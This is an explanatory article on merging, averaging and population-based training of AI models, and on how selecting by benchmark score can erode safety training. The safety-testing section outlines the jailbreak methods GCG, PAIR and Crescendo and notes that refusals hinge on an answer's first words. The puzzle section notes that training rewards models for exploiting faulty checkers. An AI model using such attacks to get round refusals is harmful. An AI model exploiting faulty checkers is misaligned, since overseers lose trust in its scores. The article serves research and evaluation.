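# Evolving, merging and averaging AI models against benchmark scores, and what happens to their safety training

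## How models are combined, scored and selected

Some developers search for an AI model by producing many candidates, scoring each on a benchmark (a fixed set of test problems with a rule for marking the answers), and keeping the best scorers or building the next candidates from them. The candidates may be parallel training runs, copies saved at different moments of one run, or blends of finished models. Model merging blends models by arithmetic on their internal numbers, without further training. It takes little enough computation to run on a laptop, and it became popular among people who build on openly released language models. *Evolutionary Optimization of Model Merging Recipes* (Akiba, Shing and colleagues, 2024) described a public ranking, the Open LLM Leaderboard, as dominated by merged models. *When Skills Meet Safety* (Ma, Shi and colleagues, 2026) put the number of merged models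 on public model hubs in the tens of thousands.

Many of the models used in these searches have had safety training, which teaches them to refuse requests such as help with a weapon or a fraud. Benchmarks of maths or coding problems contain no such requests, so a search can raise a model's score while its refusals weaken, and the developer couldn't tell from the score alone.

### The loop

In every procedure, a program produces candidate models, scores them, keeps or copies the best, and repeats. Researchers call the scoring method the fitness function, a term from evolutionary computing, and call the models whose weights go into a new candidate its parents.

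The loop can be as short as one round. In *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic* (2022), Ilharco, Ribeiro and colleagues trained a small language model, T5-base, on four text-classification tasks, then found 427 compatible checkpoints (saved copies of a model's weights) on the Hugging Face Hub, a public repository of models. They tried blending each checkpoint into their own model at several strengths and kept whichever combination scored best on data held out from training, regardless of what the checkpoint's makers had intended it for. The average score over the four tasks rose from 78.1 to 78.6.

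Larger searches repeat the cycle of merging, scoring and selecting many times. Akiba and colleagues tuned the settings of a merge with an evolutionary algorithm such as CMA-ES, which samples candidates from a normal distribution and shifts the distribution towards the best ones.

### What training optimises and what selection optimises

Ordinary training, or gradient training, changes a model's weights, the numbers that determine its output for a given input. A language model has billions of them. The aim is to reduce the loss, a quantity that grows as the model's outputs depart from those in the training data. The training program uses calculus to find the slope of the loss with respect to every weight, then moves each weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. It repeats this step many thousands of times.

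Selection needs only one score for each finished candidate and does not use gradients. The score can be anything a developer can compute, such as the share of maths problems solved. That share has no useful gradient, because each answer is either right or wrong and a tiny change in the weights usually doesn't change it. Selection can therefore optimise such scores directly, while gradient training has to optimise a substitute.

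A benchmark gives only one number for the whole model, which is far less information than a gradient, which has a value for every weight. Nobody could set billions of weights separately from so little information, so merging searches adjust far fewer numbers, such as how much each parent counts in each layer of the network. The search can then reach only models that can be made by mixing the parents.

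Even merging by hand usually involves a little selection. Ilharco and colleagues set the strength of their merges by trying several values and scoring the resulting models on held-out data. They did not use that data for gradient updates, but the scores determined which model they kept.

### Task vectors

Fine-tuning means training an existing model further on a narrower dataset, such as worked maths problems or medical text. The starting point is the base model. Subtracting the base model's weights from the fine-tuned model's weights, one by one, gives a list of changes that Ilharco and colleagues named the task vector:

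τ = θ(fine-tuned) − θ(base)

Here θ stands for all of a model's weights. Adding τ to the base restores the fine-tuned model, adding half of it gives a model halfway between the two, and subtracting it moves the base away from the fine-tuned model.

The evidence that this arithmetic works is empirical. Ilharco and colleagues added pairs of task vectors for eight image-classification tasks, and the resulting models averaged 98.9% of the accuracy of two separate specialists. The best model made by adding all eight vectors still reached 91.2%. Task vectors can evidently encode behavior as well as skills. When the researchers fine-tuned GPT-2 Large, an early language model, on toxic comments and subtracted the resulting vector from the original model, the share of toxic outputs fell from 4.8% to 0.8% with little loss of fluency.

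*Model Merging*, a doctoral thesis by Crisostomi (2026), gives a partial explanation by treating task vectors as approximate gradients. If fine-tuning were a single gradient descent step, the task vector would be that step, and adding two task vectors would equal one step of training on both tasks together. Real fine-tuning takes many steps, so this is only approximately true.

### The merging formulas

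Linear averaging is the oldest method. For N parents the merged weights are

merged = (θ₁ + θ₂ + … + θₙ) / N

or a weighted version in which the shares add up to one. When the parents are checkpoints or fine-tuned versions of one model, the result is a model soup, and a greedy soup admits a parent only if the held-out score improves. SLERP, short for spherical linear interpolation, blends two models along an arc instead of a straight line, because a straight-line average of two weight vectors is usually shorter than its parents, as Song and Zheng (2026), in *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models*, explain.

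Task arithmetic works on the changes:

merged = base + λ₁τ₁ + λ₂τ₂ + … + λₙτₙ

Each λ (lambda) sets the weight of one parent's changes. If every λ equals 1/N, the formula gives the linear average again. Larger values move the model further from the base than any average would.

Both methods let the parents' changes cancel. Yadav, Tam and colleagues (2023), in *TIES-Merging*, traced the losses to two causes. Fine-tuning shifts many weights slightly to no effect, and when one model's important change meets another's idle one, the average dilutes it. Two models may also push the same weight in opposite directions. TIES, whose name abbreviates "trim, elect sign and merge", deals with both in three steps:

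1. In each task vector, keep the largest changes by absolute size and set the rest to zero. The default keeps the top 20%.
2. For each weight, add up the surviving changes across the models. The sign of the total is the elected sign.
3. For each weight, average only those surviving changes that have the elected sign. Zeros do not count in this average.

The result, multiplied by a single λ (1 by default), goes onto the base.

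DARE, for "drop and rescale", thins out a task vector before some other method merges it. Yu, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Language Models are Super Mario*, set each change to zero at random with probability p and multiply the survivors by 1/(1 − p). A change δ then becomes 0 with probability p and δ/(1 − p) with probability 1 − p, so its expected value is

p · 0 + (1 − p) · δ/(1 − p) = δ

Yu and colleagues randomly dropped many of the changes that fine-tuning had made to a model's weights and scaled up the remaining changes to compensate. Most of a language model's weights are used to compute weighted sums of inputs, and the rescaling keeps the expected value of each sum the same. They could drop 90% of the changes, and in some models 99%, with little effect on performance. Without the rescaling, dropping 30 or 40% already did noticeable harm.

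Fine-tuning in the experiments mostly changed weights by less than 0.002. DARE failed on models with a long second round of pre-training, where the changes reached about 0.03. This is consistent with the arithmetic, since the expected value is right whatever the size of δ, but the variance around it is δ²p/(1 − p), or nine times δ² when p is 0.9. Random errors that average out over thousands of tiny changes may not do so when each change is fifteen times as large.

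### A merge worked by hand

Suppose a base model has only four weights, and two developers fine-tune it into models A and B. The table shows A and B merged by task arithmetic, with λ = 0.5 for both, and then by TIES, with λ = 1. Because there are so few weights, the trimming step keeps three out of four changes.

| | Weight 1 | Weight 2 | Weight 3 | Weight 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 1.0 | 2.0 | −1.0 | 0.5 |
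| Model A | 1.6 | 2.5 | −1.1 | 0.1 |
| Model B | 1.4 | 1.7 | −0.5 | 0.4 |
| Task vector A | +0.6 | +0.5 | −0.1 | −0.4 |
| Task vector B | +0.4 | −0.3 | +0.5 | −0.1 |
| **Task arithmetic result** | **1.5** | **2.1** | **−0.8** | **0.25** |
| A after trimming | +0.6 | +0.5 | 0 | −0.4 |
| B after trimming | +0.4 | −0.3 | +0.5 | 0 |
| Elected sign | + | + | + | − |
| Average of agreeing changes | +0.5 | +0.5 | +0.5 | −0.4 |
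| **TIES result** | **1.5** | **2.5** | **−0.5** | **0.1** |

For weight 1, the parents' changes agree and are both large, and the two methods give the same result. For weight 2, the changes have opposite signs. Task arithmetic combines A's +0.5 and B's −0.3 into a change of only +0.1, while TIES selects the plus sign, discards B's change and keeps A's value. For weight 3, TIES trims A's small change of −0.1 and applies B's +0.5 in full, while task arithmetic produces a net change of +0.2. Weight 4 decreased in both parents, but TIES trims B's slight change and uses A's value.

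In this example, TIES copies one parent's value on three of the four weights, while task arithmetic blends the parents' values on all four. If a parent's refusals depended on its change to weight 2, the two methods would affect them very differently, and which method preserved them better would depend on the parent.

The settings matter as much as the method. With λ = 1 instead of 0.5, task arithmetic would take weight 1 to 2.0, beyond its value in either parent. Papers also define the same method differently. For TIES, *A Systematic Study of In-the-Wild Model Merging for Large Language Models* (Hitit, Girrbach and Akata, 2025) divides by the total number of models, while Yadav and colleagues divide by the number that agree in sign. Dividing by the total would give weight 2 a value of 2.25 instead of 2.5.

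### No method wins everywhere

Yadav and colleagues found that TIES outperformed task arithmetic when merging models that had each learned a separate task, for example by 3.6 points on T5-large. Hitit and colleagues tested a case closer to what hobbyists do. They took four open language models of 3 to 8 billion parameters, collected twelve public fine-tuned versions of each, merged random subsets, and scored the results on sixteen benchmarks. Of six methods, including several newer than TIES, only plain task arithmetic gave reliable gains over the base model, and those were generally below 1%. It beat the base model in only about half of the merges that combined two fine-tuned versions, but in all of those that combined six or more.

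TIES stayed close to the base model's score in that study. The settings may partly explain this, since Hitit and colleagues used λ = 0.1 and kept only the top 10% of changes, which leaves the merged model very close to the base. But they had chosen those values in a preliminary comparison, and the result is still evidence against the idea that a more elaborate formula produces a better model.

*Arcee's MergeKit* (Goddard, Siriwardhana and colleagues, 2024) reports a similar result from an older comparison. When a medical model was merged with a general chat model of 7 billion parameters, linear averaging scored 48.4 on MMLU, a broad knowledge test, and DARE followed by TIES scored 41.2. *A Pipeline to Assess Merging Methods via Behavior and Internals* (2025) generally ranks the DARE and TIES combination above SLERP, but notes that linear averaging can beat the combination, depending on the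 models and settings. Nobody can yet predict from the parent models alone which merge recipe (the method plus its settings) will score best, which is the practical reason for trying many and selecting among them.

### Why the parents usually share an ancestor

All these formulas combine each weight in one network with the weight at the same position in the other, which makes sense only if both weights do the same job. They generally don't in networks that started from different random weights, because the units inside a layer have no fixed order. Swapping two units, along with their connections, doesn't change what the network computes. Suppose one unit responds to questions and its neighbour to numbers, and a second network has the same two units in the opposite order. The networks behave identically, but in their average, both units respond to a mixture of questions and numbers. A layer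 of n units has n! possible orderings (n × (n − 1) × … × 1), so two networks are very unlikely to match by chance.

Fine-tuning keeps the order it inherits. It also keeps the models close together, which matters for a second reason. Song and Zheng describe the loss as a landscape over the space of possible weights, in which trained models lie in low basins. Between two basins there may be a barrier, a stretch of the straight line where the loss rises above that of either model, and an average can land on it. For two models the following bound holds:

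loss of the average − average of the two losses ≤ (C/8) × (distance between the models)²

C is a constant for how sharply the loss can curve. Models that have stayed near their common base are therefore safe to average, but the bound guarantees very little for distant models. Measurements by Hitit and colleagues agree with this. Two of the newer methods they tried moved the merged weights several times further from the base than task arithmetic did, and both lost accuracy as the number of parents grew.

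Researchers can reorder the units of unrelated networks before averaging them, and Crisostomi's thesis presents a method that aligns several networks at once. Goddard and colleagues noted in 2024 that such techniques had not yet matched the success of merging models with a common starting point. Language models are still normally merged only with others from the same family.

### What the safety tests measure

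Studies of merging use "safety alignment" to mean a model's trained tendency to refuse harmful requests or handle them safely. The simplest measure is the refusal rate, the share of harmful requests that a model declines. A more common measure is the attack success rate (ASR), the share of harmful requests that the model answers harmfully, so a lower ASR is safer. The two rates do not always add up to 100%, because a model can fail to refuse and still produce nothing useful. Ma and colleagues put 400 requests from the public collection HarmBench to Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open chat model, and reported an ASR of 0.20, meaning that it answered about 80 of them harmfully.

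With thousands of answers to check, researchers use a second model to judge which are harmful. The usual judges are Llama Guard, a safety classifier from Meta, and the classifier that comes with HarmBench. They do not agree very well. Ma and colleagues labelled 100 answers by hand and measured how well each judge matched their labels using Cohen's kappa, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. The HarmBench classifier reached 0.78 and Llama Guard 3 only 0.42, mostly because Llama Guard 3 flagged too many answers as unsafe. Its attack success rates were 10 to 40 points higher. Ma and colleagues therefore counted an attack as successful only when both judges called the answer unsafe. The sample was small and the researchers did the labelling themselves, but the gap is wide enough that attack success rates from studies with different judges should not be compared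 directly.

Safety results also depend on how the test makes its requests. A static test puts each harmful request to the model once, in fixed wording. In an adaptive test, an attacker keeps adjusting the prompt to the model until it gets a harmful answer or reaches a set limit. GCG, a common attack, uses the model's gradients to find a string of characters that brings out a harmful answer when added to the request. In PAIR, a second language model rewrites the request, and in Crescendo, the attacker leads up to the request over several turns of conversation.

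Static test results can mislead because refusal seems to depend heavily on the first few words of the answer, so an attack that gets the model past them may meet little resistance. When two unmerged chat models were tested on the same 50 requests, the adaptive attack GCG raised the attack success rate from 0.24 to 0.48 for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, but only from 0.20 to 0.22 for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Adaptive results also depend on the attacker's budget, here 100 search steps, and a stronger attack might have succeeded more often against both models.

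A merge can also lower the attack success rate by damaging the model, since a model that refuses everything or writes nonsense would count as safe. Ma and colleagues therefore report each model's score on ordinary tasks next to its safety figures. Their six base models are all open and have at most 14 billion parameters, which is typical of research in this area.

These tests all count a model's answers to requests that someone has already classed as harmful. They don't measure its goals, so a model that refused every listed request would get a perfect score even if it pursued an unwanted aim in its everyday work.

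## Population-based training: selection while models are still learning

Population-based training (PBT) trains many copies of a neural network in parallel and periodically replaces the low scorers with altered copies of the high scorers. Unlike a merging search, which selects among finished models, PBT selects among models that are still learning, and each new copy inherits what the original has learned so far. *Population Based Training of Neural Networks* (Jaderberg, Dalibard and colleagues, 2017), from the AI company DeepMind, introduced the method as a way to tune hyperparameters, the settings that gradient training does not adjust, such as the learning rate. The learning rate determines how far each training step moves the weights.

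Developers already had two ways to tune such settings. They could start many runs at once with random settings and keep the best, which uses most of the computation on runs they discard. Or they could do a few runs at a time and learn from each, which takes much longer. Either way, they normally looked for one setting or one simple schedule to use throughout, although the best learning rate often changes during training. PBT adjusts the settings during training and takes no longer than a single run.

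### The algorithm

Each member of the population consists of its weights θ, its hyperparameters h, its latest score p and a step count t. P stands for the whole population. All members run the same loop in parallel, without waiting for one another:

1. `θ ← step(θ | h)`. The member takes one step of ordinary gradient training with its current hyperparameters.
2. `p ← eval(θ)`. The program scores the new weights.
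3. `if ready(p, t, P)`. The program checks whether the member has trained for long enough since its last change. If it hasn't, the loop skips to line 6.
4. `h′, θ′ ← exploit(h, θ, p, P)`. The program compares the member with others. A good scorer keeps its weights, while a poor one gives up its weights and hyperparameters and takes those of a better member.
5. `if θ ≠ θ′: h, θ ← explore(h′, θ′, P)`. If the member has just copied another, the program alters the copied hyperparameters and runs `eval` again.
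6. `update P with (θ, h, p, t + 1)`. The program records the member's new state where the others can read it, and the loop starts again.

When training ends, the program returns the weights with the highest score.

Developers choose the `exploit` and `explore` rules to suit the task. Jaderberg and colleagues tried three rules for `exploit`. Under truncation selection, a member in the bottom 20% of the population copies a random member of the top 20%. In a binary tournament, each member meets one random rival and copies it if the rival's score is higher. The third rule also uses one random rival, but a member copies it only if a statistical test on the last ten scores of each finds a significant difference. For `explore`, they usually multiplied each hyperparameter by 0.8 or 1.2 at random, or drew a new value from the original range.

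Population-based training mutates only the hyperparameters and copies the weights unchanged, so a copied network keeps all its learned behaviour, including behaviour that `eval` doesn't measure. Jaderberg and colleagues compare this to Lamarckian evolution, in which offspring inherit what their parents acquired during life.

The score in line 2 can also differ from the loss used in line 1, although Jaderberg and colleagues write that the two "ought to be correlated".

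### A toy example with two members

Jaderberg and colleagues illustrate this with a model that has only two weights, a and b. Its true score is

Q = 1.2 − (a² + b²)

which is highest, at 1.2, when both weights are zero. The training program doesn't know this formula. It can look up the score of any pair of weights, but it has to take its gradients from a substitute:

Q̂ = 1.2 − (h₁a² + h₂b²)

Here h₁ and h₂ are the hyperparameters. Member A has h₁ = 1 and h₂ = 0, so its training changes only a. Member B has h₁ = 0 and h₂ = 1, so its training changes only b. Both start with a and b at 0.9, where the true score is 1.2 − 1.62 = −0.42.

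If the two members train separately, A's first weight falls to zero and its second never changes, so its score rises towards 1.2 − 0.81 = 0.39. B ends with the same score because only its second weight changes. Although every training step improves the true score, both members finish far from the best solution.

In the original experiment, the weaker member copied the stronger one every four steps. To make the arithmetic easy to follow by hand, suppose each round of training halves the weight a member can move. The lower scorer then copies the other's weights but keeps its own hyperparameters. If they tie, B copies A's weights. The table gives each member's weights at the end of each round, before any copying.

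| Round | Member A (a, b) | Member B (a, b) | Best score | Best score without copying |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.45, 0.90 | 0.90, 0.45 | 0.19 | 0.19 |
| 2 | 0.225, 0.90 | 0.45, 0.45 | 0.80 | 0.34 |
| 3 | 0.225, 0.45 | 0.45, 0.225 | 0.95 | 0.38 |
| 4 | 0.1125, 0.45 | 0.225, 0.225 | 1.10 | 0.39 |
| 5 | 0.1125, 0.225 | 0.225, 0.1125 | 1.14 | 0.39 |
| 6 | 0.0563, 0.225 | 0.1125, 0.1125 | 1.17 | 0.39 |

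After round 1, B copies A's weights, so in round 2 it starts with A's progress on a and adds its own on b. Then A copies B, and they continue building on each other's progress until the score approaches 1.2.

The original version also perturbed the copying member's hyperparameters, but Jaderberg and colleagues found that most of the improvement came from the copying and only a little from the perturbation. The problem suits the method unusually well because progress on a never undoes progress on b, and a higher substitute score always means a higher true score.

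### The first experiments

Jaderberg and colleagues tested PBT on games, translation and image generation. The game-playing models used reinforcement learning, in which a model acts in an environment and adjusts its weights to earn more of a numerical reward. The researchers compared each PBT population with an equally large population that trained without copying.

| Task | Members | Score | Without PBT | With PBT |
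|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepMind Lab, 15 levels of a 3D game | 40 | % of human performance | 93 | 106 |
| Atari, 4 games | 80 | % of human performance | 147 | 181 |
| StarCraft II, 6 small tasks | 30 | % of human performance | 36 | 39 |
| English to German translation | 32 | BLEU on test text | 22.30 | 22.65 |
| Image generation | 45 | Inception score | 6.39 | 6.80 |

The translation model trained on its ordinary loss, while selection used BLEU, which measures how many word sequences a translation shares with a human one. BLEU rose by 0.52 on the text used for selection, from 23.71 to 24.23, and by 0.35 on separate test text. The model reached only 21.23 in the same number of steps with its original hand-tuned settings.

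Image generation is a harder case because its training losses don't measure image quality. One network produces images, another learns to tell them from real ones, and each trains against the other. Jaderberg and colleagues selected models on the Inception score, which is high when an image classifier labels each image with confidence and the labels vary across images. To avoid overfitting to the standard version of the score, they used a version with a different, smaller classifier. The standard score, which they had not selected on, also rose from 6.45 to 6.89, although the two scores are closely related.

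In the games, PBT helped partly by quickly making many copies of any agent that happened to explore well early on. But copying good weights was not enough by itself. When the researchers turned off parts of the method on four DeepMind Lab levels, the full version scored highest on three of them. On one, it reached 87.5, against 77.4 for random search, 56.3 when PBT copied only weights and 44.2 when it tuned only hyperparameters. Population size also mattered. With ten members, PBT did worse than random search on two of the four Atari games, and Jaderberg and colleagues recommend at least 20.

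They also drew family trees for the image generators and for one set of Atari agents. In both, every member alive at the end descended from the same initial network. Copying can remove a founding line but cannot create one, so the number of lines never rises. Several lines survived for a long time before one took over. A population of 80 can end up much less varied than its size suggests, because all its members share one ancestor's early training.

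### Greedy selection and its remedies

PBT compares members by their current scores, but a change that raises the score now may do harm later. The learning rate is the clearest example. A good schedule usually keeps it high for much of training, so that the weights can move far, and then cuts it. The cut raises accuracy immediately because smaller steps let the weights settle. Under PBT, a member that cuts its learning rate too early outscores the others and they copy it, so the whole population ends up with low learning rates before the benefit of a high one would have appeared.

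Dalibard and Jaderberg (2021), in *Faster Improvement Rate Population Based Training*, measured the damage on ImageNet, a collection of more than a million labelled photographs. They ran PBT five times with 50 members, letting it tune only the learning rate, and then trained new networks from scratch on the schedules it had found. These networks classified 71.7% of the test images correctly, compared with 76.6% for a well-known schedule designed by hand.

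Their remedy, FIRE PBT, divides the population into groups arranged in a chain. The last group runs ordinary PBT and selects on current accuracy. Each earlier group selects for weights that will improve quickly once they train with the hyperparameters of the next group along. Extra training processes, the evaluators, measure this as follows:

1. An evaluator copies the weights of a member in an earlier group.
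2. It copies the hyperparameters of the best member in the next group.
3. It trains with this combination and records how accuracy rises. The faster the rise, the higher the fitness of the member that supplied the weights.
4. If the evaluator improves significantly faster than the member that supplied the hyperparameters, that member takes over the evaluator's weights.

A network with a high learning rate may have poor accuracy now, but the evaluator measures how well its weights would do after a cut in that rate. The network can survive selection on that evidence and keep its high rate for longer.

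Progress gets harder as accuracy rises, so FIRE PBT compares improvement curves from the point where they reach the same level. Suppose one evaluator starts at 60% accuracy and reaches 66% after 1,000 steps. Another starts at 50%, reaches 60% after 400 steps, and reaches 69% after 1,000 more. From 60%, the second gained nine points and the first gained six, so the second set of weights gets the higher fitness despite its worse start. This method relies on Dalibard and Jaderberg's explicit assumption that, of two networks with similar performance and similar hyperparameters, the one that improves faster will finish better.

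Using 50 training processes, split into four groups of eight and 18 evaluators, FIRE PBT found schedules that gave 76.5% accuracy on ImageNet, essentially matching but not beating the hand-made schedule. It also learned faster and scored higher than ordinary PBT on two simulated movement tasks. The method corrects the timing of selection, but it still ultimately selects for validation accuracy, so it doesn't select for anything accuracy fails to measure, even if the developer cares about it.

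Researchers are still working on the problem. *Multiple-Frequencies Population-Based Training* (2025) traces it back to the original PBT work and, as its title indicates, evolves the population at more than one frequency. Its experiments also showed that a population can improve performance significantly without any hyperparameter tuning, simply because copies of lucky agents replace unlucky ones. *Iterated Population Based Training with Task-Agnostic Restarts* (2025) restarts training during the search. At each restart it applies shrink-perturb, a quick operation that scales down the old weights and adds noise. An earlier variant had to train new networks to imitate the old ones.

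### Evolving the reward itself

Besides the hyperparameters in these experiments, which affect how well a network learns its task, PBT can mutate the task's reward. Jaderberg, Czarnecki and colleagues (2018; published in *Science* in 2019) did this in *Human-level performance in first-person multiplayer games with population-based deep reinforcement learning*, with a population of 30 agents that played capture the flag in a modified version of the video game Quake III. Two teams tried to bring each other's flag back to their own base, and players could tag opponents to send them back to base. The team with more captures after five minutes won.

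A reward for winning alone taught the agents nothing, since a single result had to guide 4,500 actions. The researchers therefore gave each agent an internal reward for 13 kinds of event, such as picking up the flag, tagging an opponent or losing a flag to the other team. Each agent had its own list of 13 numbers, one per event, and training had two levels:

- inner level: adjust the network's weights to maximise the expected total of internal rewards;
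- outer level: adjust the 13 numbers and the hyperparameters to maximise the probability of winning.

Reinforcement learning handled the inner level and PBT the outer one. Periodically, the program drew a rival for an agent and estimated from past matches how likely each was to beat the other. Using a threshold of 70%, it had the losing agent copy the better one's network, internal rewards and hyperparameters. Each copied value then had a 5% chance of going up or down by 20%. An agent that had changed had to play 1,000 games before it could change again.

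The researchers made the starting rewards positive for events that help a team and negative for events that hurt it. Changing a reward by 20% can't flip its sign, so selection only determined how much each event counted. These weights changed considerably over 450,000 games. Early on, agents got a large reward for picking up the opponents' flag. Later this reward shrank, while the reward for tagging an opponent and the penalty for conceding a capture both doubled. Quake's own points system has no penalty for conceding a capture.

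The agents' behaviour changed over the same period. Early on, they began waiting in the opponents' base for the flag to reappear. Midway through training they commonly followed a teammate, but this behaviour then mostly disappeared, and towards the end they defended their home base more often. Jaderberg and colleagues connect the late rise in defence with the larger penalty for conceding captures. The timing fits, but it doesn't prove that the penalty caused the change.

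There is better evidence that the evolved rewards improved play. The researchers trained one population on Quake's standard points and another, otherwise identical, on evolved rewards, then had pairs of agents capture flags with no opponents. Pairs trained on standard points captured an average of 14 flags per match, and pairs trained on evolved rewards captured 23. Pairs from the complete system, which also had a more elaborate memory, captured 37. In full matches, a pair of these agents beat pairs of human players by an average of 16 flags.

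When PBT tunes only a learning rate, the developer still decides what the network is rewarded for. In capture the flag, selection partly determined this. Agents were rewarded for tagging itself, and the size of that reward depended on how often an agent's ancestors had won. Because selection was based only on wins and losses, a reward that produced an unwanted habit would have survived as long as the agents that had it kept winning.

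The danger is small in a game because winning is a fairly complete measure of success. It would be larger if the outer score were a benchmark that captured only part of what the developer wanted. The researchers in this experiment could read the 13 numbers and see how they had changed, but the habits a network learns from its rewards are much harder to inspect.

### Population-based training on language models

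PBT has mostly been used to train game-playing and robotics agents. In *Population-Based Post-Training for Large Language Models*, Xu, Petrenko and colleagues (2026) write that it has rarely been used in the later training of language models, and they present their work as one of the first systematic studies. The closest earlier method they found is PopuLoRA, also from 2026, which evolves a population of teacher models alongside a population of student models. Xu and colleagues instead trained eight copies of one model on the same task. They did this with two open models, Qwen3.5-4B and Qwen3.5-9B, which have 4 and 9 billion parameters.

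The models learned through reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a program checks each answer and usually gives 1 for success and 0 for failure. The tasks were logic puzzles from the Enigmata collection, two simulations of a personal assistant's work, and a mixture of maths, coding and other problems. Training updated only a small set of added weights (a technique called LoRA), but each copy used four high-end graphics processors for at least 66 hours, so the eight copies together used at least 2,112 processor-hours per task.

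The researchers changed PBT in two ways to suit language models. They compared members after equal amounts of computing time, because some settings make a training step many times slower. They also replaced members less often, because frequent copying reduces variety and the scores are noisy. The puzzle validation set had 229 problems with two attempts at each, so scores near 75% have a random error of two or three percentage points, and a small lead may be due to chance.

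Under their rule, only a member in the bottom quarter can change, and the change depends on its gap to the best score. It copies another member if the gap exceeds both 5% of the best score and the standard deviation of the population's scores. If the gap is smaller but still exceeds both 2% of the best score and a tenth of the standard deviation, it keeps its weights and only mutates its settings. For example, if the best score is 80% and the standard deviation is three points, a bottom-quarter member at 75% copies another member, one at 77% mutates its settings, and one at 79% continues unchanged.

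On all four tasks, the PBT populations had higher average test scores than eight independent runs with the same computing budget. Xu and colleagues report the puzzle results in most detail. They started the runs once from carefully tuned settings and once from plausible but poor ones. The table shows the percentage of test puzzles solved in the last fifth of training, averaged over all eight members and for the member that did best on the validation puzzles.

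| | Tuned start, average | Tuned start, top member | Poor start, average | Poor start, top member |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent runs | 75.40 | 78.00 | 40.87 | 45.86 |
| PBT without mutation | 77.73 | 77.76 | 70.07 | 70.47 |
| Full PBT | 77.59 | 78.12 | 76.40 | 76.74 |

From the poor start, the independent runs improved at first and then lost much of what they had gained. PBT prevented this collapse by letting failing members restart as copies of healthy ones. The benefit was far smaller from the tuned start. PBT raised the average by about two points, but its best model beat the best independent run by only 0.12 points. Mutation added nothing from the tuned start, which fits the earlier evidence that much of PBT's benefit comes from copying.

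Besides changing the speed of learning, the search could switch between two reinforcement learning objectives and alter how often each of 35 families of puzzles appeared in training. The weights for these families all started at 1, and by the end of the run from the poor start, most were between 0.14 and 5.28. Selection had therefore changed what the models practised, although they were still rewarded for correct answers.

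PBT could also mutate the evaluation temperature, which controls how random a model's answers are. A member could therefore score higher without any change in its weights, which the independent runs could not do. Temperature mutation can't explain the gain from the tuned start, since PBT without mutation did equally well there. It may explain some of the gap between 70.07 and 76.40 from the poor start, where the typical temperature fell from 0.1 to 0.057, close to the lowest value allowed.

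Xu and colleagues had to fix the puzzle collection before using it. About half the boards in one sliding-tile puzzle had no solution because of an error in the program that generated them, so a model that always answered "no solution" would have earned about half the marks. In two number puzzles, the checker accepted arithmetic operations that the rules forbade. Such faults do extra harm in PBT because training rewards models for exploiting them, and selection then copies the models that exploit them most.

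They also tracked two properties that their fitness function left out. In a population of 16, the models' answers quickly became shorter, then stayed about the same length. After that, accuracy rose as the models' word choices became less varied (the correlation between accuracy and variety was −0.71). These and the behaviour counts from capture the flag are the measurements of unselected traits in the PBT experiments described here. None of the experiments reports a refusal rate or any other test of safety training. The puzzle runs gave no reward for refusing harmful requests and omitted the penalty many developers use to keep a model's answers close to those of its starting model.

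## Averaging checkpoints and fine-tuned models

Developers who fine-tune a model usually try many combinations of hyperparameters, keep the run that scores best on held-out data, and discard the rest. Wortsman, Ilharco and colleagues (2022), in *Model soups*, proposed averaging the weights from several runs instead. The averaged model, called a soup, takes no more compute to run than a single model, whereas an ensemble, which averages the outputs of several models, has to run all of them on every input.

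### Uniform and greedy soups

A uniform soup gives every fine-tuned model equal weight, so a few bad runs can spoil it. Wortsman and colleagues therefore relied mainly on the greedy soup, which they made as follows:

1. Score every fine-tuned model on held-out data and sort the models from best to worst.
2. Start the soup with the best model.
3. Average the next model on the list with those already in the soup, all with equal weight, and score the result.
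4. Keep the new model if the score is at least as high as before. Otherwise leave it out.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 to the end of the list.

Suppose four runs, A to D, score 80.0, 79.6, 79.1 and 78.2 on the held-out data. The scores in this example are invented.

| Models averaged | Held-out score | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| A | 80.0 | Start with A |
| A, B | 80.6 | Keep B |
| A, B, C | 80.3 | Leave out C |
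| A, B, D | 80.9 | Keep D |

The final soup is (A + B + D)/3. It includes D, which has the lowest score of the four, but not C, because selection depends only on how adding a model changes the soup's score. Possibly C made much the same errors as A and B, while D made different ones.

Selection happens when the developer sorts the models and decides whether to keep each one. The averaging itself uses no scores. It cancels some of the chance differences between runs, such as those caused by the order of the training data, and would do so even if the developer had picked the models without seeing their scores.

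A greedy soup can never score below the best single model on the held-out data, because the procedure starts with that model and rejects any change that lowers the score. It may still score lower on new data. The developer in the example tried several averages and kept the one with the highest score, so part of the 80.9 may be luck. Wortsman and colleagues avoided this problem on ImageNet by holding back about 2% of the training images, using them to choose the ingredients, and reporting accuracy on the separate test images.

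They fine-tuned CLIP, a model trained on images and their captions, 72 times, with randomly chosen hyperparameters each time. The greedy soup kept five of the resulting models. The table shows the percentage of images classified correctly in ImageNet and the average percentage across five test sets with unusual images such as sketches.

| | ImageNet | Unusual images |
|---|---|---|
| Best single model | 80.38 | 47.83 |
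| Uniform soup | 79.97 | 51.45 |
| Greedy soup | 81.03 | 50.75 |
| Ensemble | 81.19 | 50.77 |
| Greedy ensemble | 81.90 | 49.44 |

The selection did not use the unusual images. Averaging all 72 models raised accuracy on those images by 3.6 points over the best single model, but choosing which models to average by ImageNet score reduced that gain by 0.7 points. Greedy selection had a similar effect on the ensemble, which gained 0.7 points on ImageNet and lost 1.3 on the unusual images.

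With a much larger image model, ViT-G, the greedy soup kept 14 of 58 versions and reached 90.94% on ImageNet, a record at the time. The version with the best held-out score reached 90.72%. Gains were less consistent on four text-classification tasks, from zero to 1.4 points.

### Why an average can beat all its ingredients

Averaging helps most when the runs have missed the best value in different directions. For example, a model with one weight, w, and a loss of w² does best when w is zero. If one run ends at 1.0 and another at −0.6, their losses are 1.0 and 0.36, but their average, 0.2, has a loss of only 0.04. If the second run had ended at +0.6, the average would be 0.8 and its loss 0.64, worse than the better run's 0.36.

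Wortsman and colleagues found the same pattern in real networks. They compared how fine-tuning had changed pairs of models and found that averaging helped more when the angle between the two sets of changes was closer to 90 degrees. Varying the learning rate, the random seed or the way they altered the training images produced wider angles. The discarded runs of a hyperparameter search are therefore useful for averaging because their settings differ.

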